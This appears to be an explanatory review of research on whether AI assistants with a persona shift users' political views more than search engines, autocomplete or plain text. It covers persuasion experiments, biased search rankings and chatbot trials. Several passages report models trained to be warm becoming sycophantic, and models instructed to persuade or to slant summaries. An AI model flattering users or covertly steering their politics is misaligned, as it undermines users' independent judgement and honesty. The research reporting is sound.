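# Whether AI assistants with a persona influence users' politics more than impersonal tools

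## What a persona is and how political influence is measured

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to write new text. People ask them about taxes, immigration and elections, and the answers can change opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; since extended to work from October 2025) is a survey that describes an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that experiment, a single written message from a model shifted attitudes to a policy by about 6 points out of 100, compared with a control group.

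Many assistants also have a persona. They have a name, use the word "I", express sympathy and keep the same manner from one day to the next. Search engines and autocomplete do none of this. Whether a persona adds political influence beyond that of the facts and arguments is a separate question from whether the text persuades. Noels and colleagues do not list persona among their five factors behind a model's persuasiveness: whether the exchange is interactive, how capable the model is, whether users know that an AI wrote the text, how the prompt directs the model, and how well the message fits the individual.

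### One question, three systems

Suppose a voter wants to know whether the city should introduce rent control. A search engine returns ranked links to a newspaper editorial, an economist's blog, a tenants' union and an encyclopedia entry. A plain text generator, with no name or greeting, returns three paragraphs on rents, new construction and the tenants who don't move. An assistant named Maya returns the same three paragraphs, but opens with "I know how stressful rent can be", adds "I think new construction is the part to watch", and ends by asking about the voter's lease.

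| Feature | Search engine | Plain text generator | Named assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent speaker | Many outside authors | Nobody in particular | One character |
| Word "I" | Only inside the linked pages | Absent | Present |
| Friendliness | None from the engine | None | Sympathy, interest in the user |
| Stated opinion | Whatever the linked authors hold | None | "I think" |
| Choice of arguments | Ranking system, then the reader | Model | Model |
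| Next step | A new search | A new request | The same conversation goes on |

The search engine and Maya differ in every row. If Maya's users ended up with different views on rent control than the search engine's users, the character could be the cause, but so could the single ready-made answer or the ease of asking a follow-up. The plain generator is a much closer comparison because it gives the same information as Maya and differs mainly in manner.

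A *persona* is the consistent character an AI system presents through its name, first-person voice, tone, and stated feelings or identity. An *impersonal tool* supplies information or text without presenting itself as someone. Search engines, autocomplete, the plain generator and fixed text such as a leaflet are impersonal tools. An *anthropomorphic cue* is a design feature that invites people to treat a system as human-like.

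Researchers have listed many such cues. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates self-referential cues, such as "I" and "me", from identity cues, such as a human name or the role of tutor. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) adds wording that implies a relationship, such as addressing users by name or saying "we" for the user and the system together. The catalogue in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Feine and colleagues, includes cues other than wording, such as the pitch and tempo of a voice, a typing indicator, a name tag and the system's response time.

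Real products combine these cues. A company that adds a voice mode to its assistant changes the sound, the pace and probably the length of the answers at once, so comparing the product before and after can't show which change mattered. Some cues are also part of an answer's content. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing model answers, includes nine anthropomorphic cues, among them stated desires, empathy and *validation*, which means affirming the user's opinions or feelings. An answer that affirms a voter's view of rent control also conveys something about rent control. It may also be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of the facts. Maya's "I think" likewise both sounds human and presents a view. An experimenter who wants to vary the persona but not the content has to decide whether such phrases count as persona or content.

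### Direct and total effects

The *direct persona effect* is the extra attitude change a persona causes when the arguments and facts stay the same. The *total persona effect* also includes any attitude change that occurs because the persona alters what the model says or how often and how openly people talk to it.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let Y(p, c, u) be a user's attitude afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. Here p is 1 with a persona and 0 without one, c is the content of the answers, and u is use, meaning how often people talk to the system and how much they tell it. Content and use take the values c₀ and u₀ without the persona, and c₁ and u₁ with it. Averaging over users:

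Direct effect = Y(1, c₀, u₀) − Y(0, c₀, u₀)

Total effect = Y(1, c₁, u₁) − Y(0, c₀, u₀)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation with an impersonal tool moves people 3 points towards rent control, and the same words from Maya also move them 3 points, so the direct effect is zero. If people enjoy Maya enough to return for a second conversation, while the tool's users don't return, and that conversation moves them another 2 points, the total effect is 2. The two effects can also differ in sign. Suppose Maya's manner adds 1 point to the effect of any text, but the friendlier model is also more agreeable and leaves out most of its argument, so the text alone moves people 1 point instead of 3. Maya's users then shift by 2 points and the plain tool's users by 3, which makes the direct effect +1 and the total effect −1.

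*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training language models to sound warm can change the content of their answers, making them less accurate and more sycophantic.

A laboratory study that gives every participant the same script therefore cannot measure the total effect, because the script blocks the other two channels. A trial that compares two working products can measure the total effect, but not how much of it came from the character, and the result may no longer hold after the company updates the model. A regulator considering whether to restrict human-like assistants needs to know the total effect, while a researcher studying whether people believe an argument more readily when it comes from an assistant with a persona needs the direct effect.

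### Why a persona might add influence

The theory of *computers as social actors* comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, who ran many experiments in the 1990s on how people treat machines. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes them, people answered a polite computer politely, applied gender expectations to computers with gender cues and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment. Reeves and Nass argued that people evolved to respond automatically to rich social signals because, for most of human history, only living creatures gave them off. On this account, a persona can influence users without *perceived agency*, the degree to which a user thinks a system has beliefs, intentions or a mind of its own.

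An early experiment comes close to testing the direct effect. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discuss each object with a computer and then rank them again. The computer gave everyone identical information. The experimenters told some students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and told some that they belonged to the "blue team" along with a "blue computer". Students with a shared evaluation moved their final rankings closer to the computer's and rated its information as better and friendlier. The team label had no detectable effect on anything. This counts against the idea that a persona adds influence, since a label resembles a persona more than a shared evaluation does. A shared evaluation also gives people a practical reason to coordinate.

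Later evidence for the theory is mixed. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment in which people rated a computer higher when that same computer asked for the evaluation than when another one did. The original, with 10 people per condition, found average ratings of 5.6 and 4.5. With 132 participants, Heyselaar found 5.7 in both conditions, and suggests that the social response wears off as a technology becomes familiar. Another possible explanation is that participants today assume all computers share data, and so are polite to both. The program also avoided the word "I" and had no voice or face, which makes it a poor stand-in for a modern assistant. The older experiments are limited too, since they mostly used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. In a meta-analysis, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025),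 in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, found that people respond to artificial agents much as they do to humans in functional respects, but attribute social and moral qualities to them less strongly.

*Source credibility* is the older idea that people accept more from a speaker they trust. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students booklets of four short articles and varied the name at the end of each. That name is a *source label*, meaning what users are told about who or what produced a message. For instance, an article on atomic submarines carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 per cent rated trustworthy. Students gave their opinions five days before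 reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main analysis covers 244 cases, four articles for each of 61 students. Opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases with a trusted source and 6.6 per cent with a distrusted one. Students learned as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones.

This suggests that a persona that raises trust in an assistant should also make it more persuasive. The study also gives reasons to expect a modest effect. Few design choices could create a gap in trust as large as the one between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. The article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under the distrusted name. Four weeks later the overall difference had vanished, as agreement with the trusted sources fell and agreement with the distrusted ones rose. Because no article came from a neutral source, Hovland and Weiss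 could not tell whether trust had increased influence or distrust had reduced it, though they leaned towards the second explanation. Any experiment that compares an appealing persona with an off-putting one, but leaves out the impersonal version, has the same uncertainty.

The *elaboration likelihood model* helps predict when the source of a message should affect persuasion. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe two routes by which attitudes change. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, which takes both motivation and ability. On the peripheral route, they rely on simple cues, such as an attractive or expert source. Cues matter more when people scrutinize the arguments less, and attitudes based on cues fade sooner and predict behaviour less well. A persona should therefore have the most influence on voters who know and care little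 about an issue, and the least on those with a stake in it, such as landlords or tenants reading about rent control. To the extent that facts drive persuasion in AI conversations, a persona should have less influence.

Under the model, a persona will not necessarily make an assistant more persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo developed it because decades of research had found that almost every variable, including source expertise, increased persuasion in some studies, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. A feature of the source can also change how hard people think about a message. If a likeable assistant makes users read more closely, strong arguments should become more persuasive and weak ones less so.

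### Why it might add none, or cost some

People also have a rule of thumb, which Sundar (2008) calls the *machine heuristic* in *The MAIN Model*, that a machine's choices must be objective and free of ideological bias. In an experiment by Sundar and Nass, participants read identical online news stories and rated them higher when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar expects a human-like interface to weaken this impression of objectivity. If so, having a character should make Maya less convincing than the plain generator on a contested political question.

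The evidence for this idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. Ratings of a news story do not measure changes of opinion, and only some people seem to believe in the heuristic. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people book flights online and found them more willing to reveal credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Penn State reported that the kind of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the heuristic. The result still matters because disclosure is one of the channels that separate the total effect from the direct one. The assumption that people open up more to a human-like system therefore needs testing too.

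In 1994, the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the *persuasion knowledge model*. They argued that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and that recognizing a tactic changes what it means to them. For example, a customer comes to see a salesperson's compliment as part of the sale. People can then discount the message or argue back. A persona could trigger this response because it can seem to have motives, unlike a table of rent statistics. Perceived agency would then reduce the persona's influence.

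Hovland and Weiss recount an older finding that fits the model. An Army orientation film changed soldiers' opinions less if they thought its purpose was "propagandistic" than if they thought it was "informational". They caution that suspicious people may simply be harder to persuade in general. The model also depends on people recognizing an attempt to persuade them. A voter who feels that Maya is only helping sees no such attempt, and *warmth*, meaning signals of friendliness and good intent as distinct from competence, may hide one as easily as expose it.

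These theories can all be partly right. If a persona gains some influence through social habit and loses some by looking less objective, its average effect may be close to zero even if it strongly influences some users. An experiment that records only the average would miss this, so the better ones also measure how human-like, biased or pushy participants found the system.

### How an experiment measures influence

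A typical persuasion experiment asks participants how strongly they support a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assigns them to groups. The groups read a message or have a conversation, and everyone answers the same question again. Random assignment is needed because people who choose a chatty assistant probably differ from people who choose a search box, for example in age or politics. It evens out such differences, apart from those left by chance. A control group, which reads nothing or talks about something unrelated, shows how much answers change without the persuasion attempt.

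To isolate the effect of a persona, a study needs a third group that gets the same text without the persona. Suppose support for rent control rises from 50 to 51 in the control group, to 57 among people who read a plain text, and to 58 among people who get the same text from Maya. The text has an effect of 6 *percentage points* (pp), the unit for movement on the 0 to 100 scale. The direct persona effect is 1 pp. A study without the plain-text group would correctly report that Maya moved opinion by 7 pp, but it couldn't separate the persona's effect from the text's.

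The other common unit is the *standard deviation* (SD), which expresses a change relative to how much people's answers differ. If answers on rent control have a standard deviation of 25 points, the text's effect is 0.24 SD and the persona's is 0.04 SD. The SD lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. The percentages in Hovland and Weiss count how many cases moved, not how far, so they are in neither unit.

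Detecting small effects requires very large samples. Heyselaar calculated that 128 participants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD between two groups. The number required grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 3,200 people and one of 0.04 SD about 20,000. Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces the number needed. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the 20,000 to roughly 7,200. Even so, a persona study with a few hundred participants that finds "no effect" may only have ruled out a large one.

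Studies also differ in what they count as influence. Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from a communication, where an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. Noels and colleagues use a narrower definition, an intentional attempt to change someone in a specified direction. This excludes much of the influence that could occur in everyday use, because a model may have a *political tilt*, a systematic lean in its answers towards one side of political questions, without anyone having set out to persuade.

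Persuasion is also distinct from reliance, trust and liking, which experimenters often measure alongside it. Yazan and colleagues define reliance as following the AI's advice in a decision. Drawing on earlier work on automation, they describe trust as the attitude that links beliefs about a system to the intention to rely on it. Liking is a favourable feeling towards the source. A voter may like Maya without changing their mind about rent control, or follow its suggestion on an obscure ballot measure without forming an opinion of it. In their trial of warm and neutral assistants, Yazan and colleagues found that the cues that changed persuasion did not detectably change reliance.

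## How search engines, autocomplete and other impersonal tools shift political views

Tools with no persona can already change political opinions, and any persona effect adds to that baseline. The order of a search engine's results strongly affects which pages people open, even though the search engine writes no arguments. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact*, tested how far that order alone can change how people intend to vote. Epstein (2023) later reproduced the whole paper in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

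### Biased search rankings

In all five experiments, participants rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then read about the election using a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which listed real web pages, and answered the same questions again. In the first four experiments, everyone had up to 15 minutes and could open the same 30 pages, but the order of the pages differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to the first candidate at the top and those most favourable to the rival at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Participants clicked mostly on the top results and spent most of their time on the first page of the list, so people in the biased groups read mainly one side even though they chose every link themselves.

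The first three experiments each had 102 people in San Diego. The participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott from Australia's 2010 election. The number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 48.4, 63.3 and 36.7 per cent. In an online experiment with 2,100 Americans, it rose by 37.1 per cent.

Epstein and Robertson call this figure "vote manipulation power". It is the percentage increase in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate, which is easy to mistake for the increase in the candidate's share of the vote. In the online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the biased groups supported the favoured candidate before searching, and 961 did afterwards. The extra 260 people are 37.1 per cent of 701, but the candidate's share of the vote rose by 18.6 percentage points, from 50.1 to 68.6 per cent.

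The fifth experiment came closest to a real campaign. It involved 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, and the rankings favoured one of three leading candidates, all of whom the participants knew well. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6 per cent. Since each candidate was favoured in one of the three groups, about a third of participants must have supported the favoured candidate at the start, so the rise comes to roughly 3.5 percentage points, about a fifth of the shift in the American online experiment. Epstein and Robertson also give a figure of 19.8 per cent, but it is inflated because it leaves out 56 people with "oppositional responses", who moved away from the favoured candidate.

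Later experiments found similar effects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election and found a rise of 39.0 per cent. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested issues instead of candidates, using 2016 data from people without strong beliefs on the topic. Biased rankings increased support for the favoured view by 25.0 per cent on artificial intelligence, 30.9 per cent on fracking and 17.8 per cent on whether people are born gay. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* found a larger effect, 51.5 per cent, from the ordering of YouTube videos. Repetition also seems to strengthen the effect. In one experiment in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, the rise grew from 14.3 per cent after one biased search to 22.6 per cent after three.

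These experiments show that ranking can influence people, but most of them created nearly ideal conditions for it. The participants had few prior opinions, the sorting was almost total, and participants answered the second set of questions straight after the search. Most of the studies also come from Epstein's own institute. Epstein nevertheless concluded in a ProMarket article that Google has "likely been determining the outcomes" of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments don't show that Google's real rankings favour one side heavily, or that the effect lasts until polling day despite everything else voters see, and his conclusion requires both.

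Real search rankings also lean politically, though in a different sense. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used automated browsers to put neutral questions to four search engines before the 2024 European and American elections. In Europe, results from all four engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. In the United States, 83 per cent of the issues raised in Google's results matter more to Republican voters, or 62 per cent if the economy is left out. The audit counted mentions in headlines and web addresses, and a headline that mentions a far-right party may well be critical of it, whereas Kadoodle's rankings put the most favourable pages first.

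### One answer in place of a list

Search engines have long shown a short answer in a box above the results, and voice assistants give only the answer. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested both formats in three experiments with 1,736 Americans.

In the first experiment, with 421 people, a biased answer box appeared above search results with the same bias. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7 per cent with the box and 44.1 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment, with 177 people, put a biased box above balanced results, and support rose by 38.6 per cent. The box used blunt wording, such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate".

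Votes in the second experiment moved much more than opinions did. Participants' trust in and liking for the favoured candidate did not change detectably relative to the rival. Their voting preference shifted by an average of 0.9 points on an 11-point scale, or about 9 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations). A forced choice between two unknown politicians can turn a slight preference into a changed vote. Participants who had no other information may also have followed the box as a hint, or guessed what the researchers wanted.

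The third experiment, with 1,138 people, used a simulated voice assistant called Dyslexa. Participants picked questions from a list and heard the answers. The two biased groups heard the same answers with the candidates' names swapped, so the argument was equally strong for either side, though the claims could not be true of both. One biased answer raised support for the favoured candidate by 43.8 per cent, and six raised it by 65.8 per cent.

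Dyslexa is a borderline case of an impersonal tool because it has a name and a voice. These cues may have contributed to the result, but the experiment cannot show whether they did, because no participants read the same answers as plain text. Comparing Dyslexa with the answer box cannot isolate the effect of the cues either, because the election, the answers and the rest of the screen also differed.

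The table converts the main results into percentage points. The last column uses reported counts where available and otherwise assumes that the favoured side began with an even share of support, which random assignment makes roughly true.

| What was biased | Participants | Rise in number of supporters | Approximate rise in share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search order, Australian candidates, San Diego (first experiment) | 102 | 48.4% | 22 pp |
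| Search order, Australian candidates, US online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19 pp |
| Search order, Indian candidates during the campaign | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.5 pp |
| Search order, British candidates | 1,200 | 39.0% | 20 pp |
| Search order, views on artificial intelligence | 378 | 25.0% | 13 pp |
| Answer box above balanced results | 177 | 38.6% | 19 pp |
| One spoken answer | 222 | 43.8% | 22 pp |
| Six spoken answers | 230 | 65.8% | 33 pp |

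The figures describe people switching sides, so they can't be compared with the 6-point shift on an attitude scale that Hackenburg and colleagues found for a single written message. Judging by the low Indian figure, familiarity seems to matter more than the kind of tool. That fits the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people rely more on simple cues when they know little.

### Suggestions while writing

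Autocomplete influences people while they are writing rather than looking for information. Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student in information science, ran the first large experiment on this. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that he asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions leaned for or against. They argued for the suggested side twice as often as people who wrote without AI, and more of them said afterwards that they held that view.

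In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this to more political topics, including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Their two preregistered experiments had 2,582 participants. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or roughly 12 percentage points. Attitudes moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

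Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance, and that the effect held across topics and among participants of all political leanings. People may start to adopt a view because they have written it in their own paragraph, but that cannot fully explain the effect if people who rejected the suggestions also changed their views. Reading one-sided suggestions while thinking about a topic may be enough to bring some arguments to mind and crowd out others.

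The writing assistant never introduced itself or expressed a feeling, yet the way it delivered its content still added to its influence. An experiment comparing a friendly chatbot with a static leaflet could therefore find a similar difference in influence and wrongly attribute it to the chatbot's persona.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants in these studies did not report any bias. In the first San Diego experiment, 75 per cent showed no awareness that the rankings were one-sided. Epstein and Robertson then disguised the bias by swapping the third result with one that favoured the rival. Nobody in the biased groups showed awareness of the bias, and support for the favoured candidate still rose by 36.7 per cent. With the same disguise, 8.6 per cent showed awareness in the American online experiment. Undisguised bias is easier to see, and Epstein and Li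 found that 38.2 per cent noticed it in the rankings on artificial intelligence. Most users of the biased autocomplete were also unaware of the bias, according to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the Williams-Ceci paper.

The search figures for awareness of bias are probably too low. To avoid suggesting the idea, the researchers asked participants only whether anything had "bothered" them, then looked for words such as "biased" in the replies. This method missed many people in the 2017 experiments, where only 21.5 per cent of those shown a banner at the top of the results saying that the rankings favoured a named candidate were counted as aware of the bias.

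Noticing the bias did not reliably protect people. Among participants in the 2017 study who saw no banner, support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9 per cent among those who noticed the bias and 36.8 per cent among those who did not. Epstein argues that people trust computer rankings so much that they take a lopsided list as proof that one candidate is better. But careful readers may both notice the bias more often and absorb more of what they read, which would produce the same pattern without any special trust in computers. With the answer box above balanced results, support rose more among people who did not notice the bias (44.4 per cent) than among those who did (12.5 per cent).

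Explicit warnings worked better in search. In the 2017 experiments, the banner cut the rise in support from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured cut the rise to 13.8 per cent. People who saw these labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, which favoured the other candidate. Only a list that alternated between the two candidates eliminated the effect.

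In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their views, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This may be because a writer who distrusts a suggestion still has to come up with the missing arguments alone, whereas someone with a labelled list of search results can click on the other side's pages. The result is a problem for the persuasion knowledge model, which predicts that people resist influence once they recognize it. It suggests that a biased assistant can shift users' views even if it does not look like a neutral tool.

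### Chatbots against self-directed search

The experiments described so far used deliberate bias. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues instead ran randomized trials at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, to test whether people who research politics with an ordinary chatbot end up with different views from people who use a search engine (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Their survey after Britain's 2024 election suggested that as many as 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

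The trials had 2,858 participants, 1,147 of them in the main comparison. Each person researched two randomly assigned topics out of four: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They were also randomly assigned to use either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). The other two topics showed how much answers changed without any research. Before and after the research, participants rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed with true and false statements, progressive and conservative views, and statements about trust in institutions.

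Research increased people's belief in true statements relative to false ones (coefficient 0.26, 95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.32). This effect differed by only 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) between chatbots and search. The chatbot group took 17.9 minutes for both topics, slightly less than the search group's 19.8.

Research also moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones, with a coefficient of 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33). The difference between the two methods was again 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16). These coefficients are log-odds from a model of ordered ratings, not percentage points or standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.23 means research raised the odds of a higher rating by about 26 per cent for progressive statements relative to conservative ones, compared with topics the person did not research.

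In the trial, people who searched for their own sources shifted in a progressive direction by nearly the same amount as people who used chatbots, so the models' political tilt need not explain the shift. Both groups may have found similar facts. The wording of the statements, or what this particular sample looked for, could also have produced the shift.

The result is weaker evidence of equivalence than it appears. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and 0.05 were too small to matter, and they count the result as support for equivalence because their interval contains this whole range. The usual test requires the interval to fall inside the range. If the average effect on political views is 0.23, the interval for the difference is consistent with a chatbot effect anywhere from about 40 per cent smaller than the search engines' to about twice as large.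 The trial therefore makes a very large extra effect of chatbots unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a persona, because chatbots and search engines differ in much more than manner. The chatbots' human-like style could have increased their influence while another feature reduced it. Still, the chatbots did not clearly have more political influence than a list of links, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a conversational manner greatly increases influence in ordinary fact-finding.

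The trial also covered only one country, four issues and short sessions, and none of the models had a strong political tilt. The models are now several generations old, and the trial did not include the newest chatbots of the time, which could search the web. Experiments with deliberately tilted chatbots have found larger effects on political views.

### Why telling the model to persuade made no difference

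In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to be persuasive or sycophantic. The instructions had no detectable effect on belief in true and false statements (difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12), and results for the other outcomes were similar. This seems to conflict with the many experiments in which people move towards a position after a model argues for it.

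The design explains much of the conflict. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side of each issue, which matched the user's existing view half the time. The analysis compared people whose model had special instructions with people whose model did not, but did not measure whether they moved towards the side the model argued for. If the model moved half its users 5 points towards stricter immigration rules and the other half 5 points away, the average change would be zero. The sycophantic version has a similar problem, since it would push progressives and conservatives in opposite directions. The measure of extremism could not detect this either, because it counted people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, not people who became more extreme on the side where they started.

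The task probably mattered too, because participants were looking for facts and could steer the conversation back to them, while in a typical persuasion experiment the model chooses which arguments to press. A general instruction to be persuasive may also have changed GPT-4o's answers very little. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that such instructions did not make people less accurate on average, but it provides little evidence of how far a model can move people towards a chosen political position.

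### AI summaries in search

Search engines have become harder to distinguish from assistants since the trials, because Google and Bing now often place a summary by a language model above their links. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their comparison, since someone who uses a search engine today may get much of the answer from a model.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested AI search summaries with 2,004 American adults. Participants looked at a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All pages on a topic listed the same 12 results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information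 from the headlines and snippets already on the page.

The summaries still changed attitudes. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on a 6-point scale, and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favourable (7.5 to 8 percentage points, or about 0.25 standard deviations (SD)). Summaries of harms also changed support for related policies by 0.23 SD, while summaries of benefits had no detectable effect on it. Summaries affected attitudes somewhat more at the top of the page than in the middle. People with more general trust in AI were more easily persuaded on several measures.

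This effect came from selecting one side of a balanced page and presenting it as a ready-made answer. It did not come from a persona, since a search summary has no name and does not say "I". A comparison between Maya and a traditional list of links would count this effect as part of Maya's influence. The study is clearly limited as a guide to politics because all four topics concerned health, participants could not click on the results, and they answered immediately after reading.

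The researchers also made their summaries one-sided on purpose, while real summaries may reduce bias. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias and Negative Affect* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. In the audit by Damião and colleagues, the two chatbots gave more balanced answers than the search engines, although they also mentioned some parties, including the far right and the Greens, more than expected. A summary that draws evenly on a slanted list of results could therefore give users a more balanced picture than the links beneath it.

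## What makes a conversation with an AI persuasive

An AI summary presents an argument once, in about 100 words, while a chatbot can answer objections, bring up new evidence and continue for as long as the user keeps typing. If that makes the chatbot more persuasive, the cause could be the extra information or the experience of talking with someone. A persona would increase the effect more if the cause is the experience of talking with someone.

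Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on what makes a conversation with an AI persuasive. In three studies covering 707 issues, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again. The conversations could last from two to ten rounds, and averaged seven rounds and nine minutes.

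### Conversation against fixed text

Some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of talking to it. The conversation moved attitudes 2.94 percentage points further than the message with GPT-4o (41 per cent more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52 per cent more). These figures imply that the message moved attitudes by about 7 points and the conversation by just over 10, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

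The extra 3 percentage points do not isolate the effect of having a conversation partner, because a nine-minute discussion also contains far more material than a 200-word text. The studies did not test a fixed text as long as the conversations.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to holding the arguments constant. The study randomly assigned about 850 Americans with a definite view on immigration levels to a GPT-4o chatbot, a human persuader or a page of text. All three drew on the same list of arguments for moving towards the middle of a 7-point scale. The page printed the list word for word. The human persuaders earned a $1 bonus if they changed their partner's opinion. Readers of the page moved furthest towards the middle and people who talked to a human moved least, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

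With about 280 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit from conversation. It also had no untreated group and excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement towards the middle may be random variation in people's answers. That problem affects the size of the three effects more than the comparison between them.

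*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages or holding a conversation. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their background, or had a six-round conversation. All three approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. To check that only the presentation differed, the researchers had a model summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped strongly across the conditions.

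Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result "contrasts sharply" with that of Argyle and colleagues, but the conflict may be small. Argyle and colleagues' experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 percentage points or more. If a message shifts opinion by 3 points and a conversation increases that effect by 41 to 52 per cent, the gain is 1.2 to 1.6 points, which those experiments could easily have missed.

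| Experiment | Fixed text | Arguments the same in both? | Extra effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word message | No, the conversation held more | +2.94 pp (GPT-4o), +3.60 pp (GPT-4.5) |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic message | Main argument broadly similar | None detected |
| Walter | List of arguments | Same list, reworded by the chatbot | None detected |

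The benefit of conversation shows up clearly only where the conversation could also deliver more content.

### Facts and information density

Hackenburg and colleagues tested which kind of argument works best by randomly giving each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for facts and evidence, stories, appeals to what other people think, or *moral reframing*, which ties a position to the listener's own values. The prompt for facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt.

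The researchers then counted *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Across all conditions in the studies, information density accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasion, or 75 per cent among models that had received their final training from commercial developers.

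This evidence is partly correlational. The researchers randomized the prompts, so the information prompt's advantage is causal, but they did not randomize the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts per study, the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

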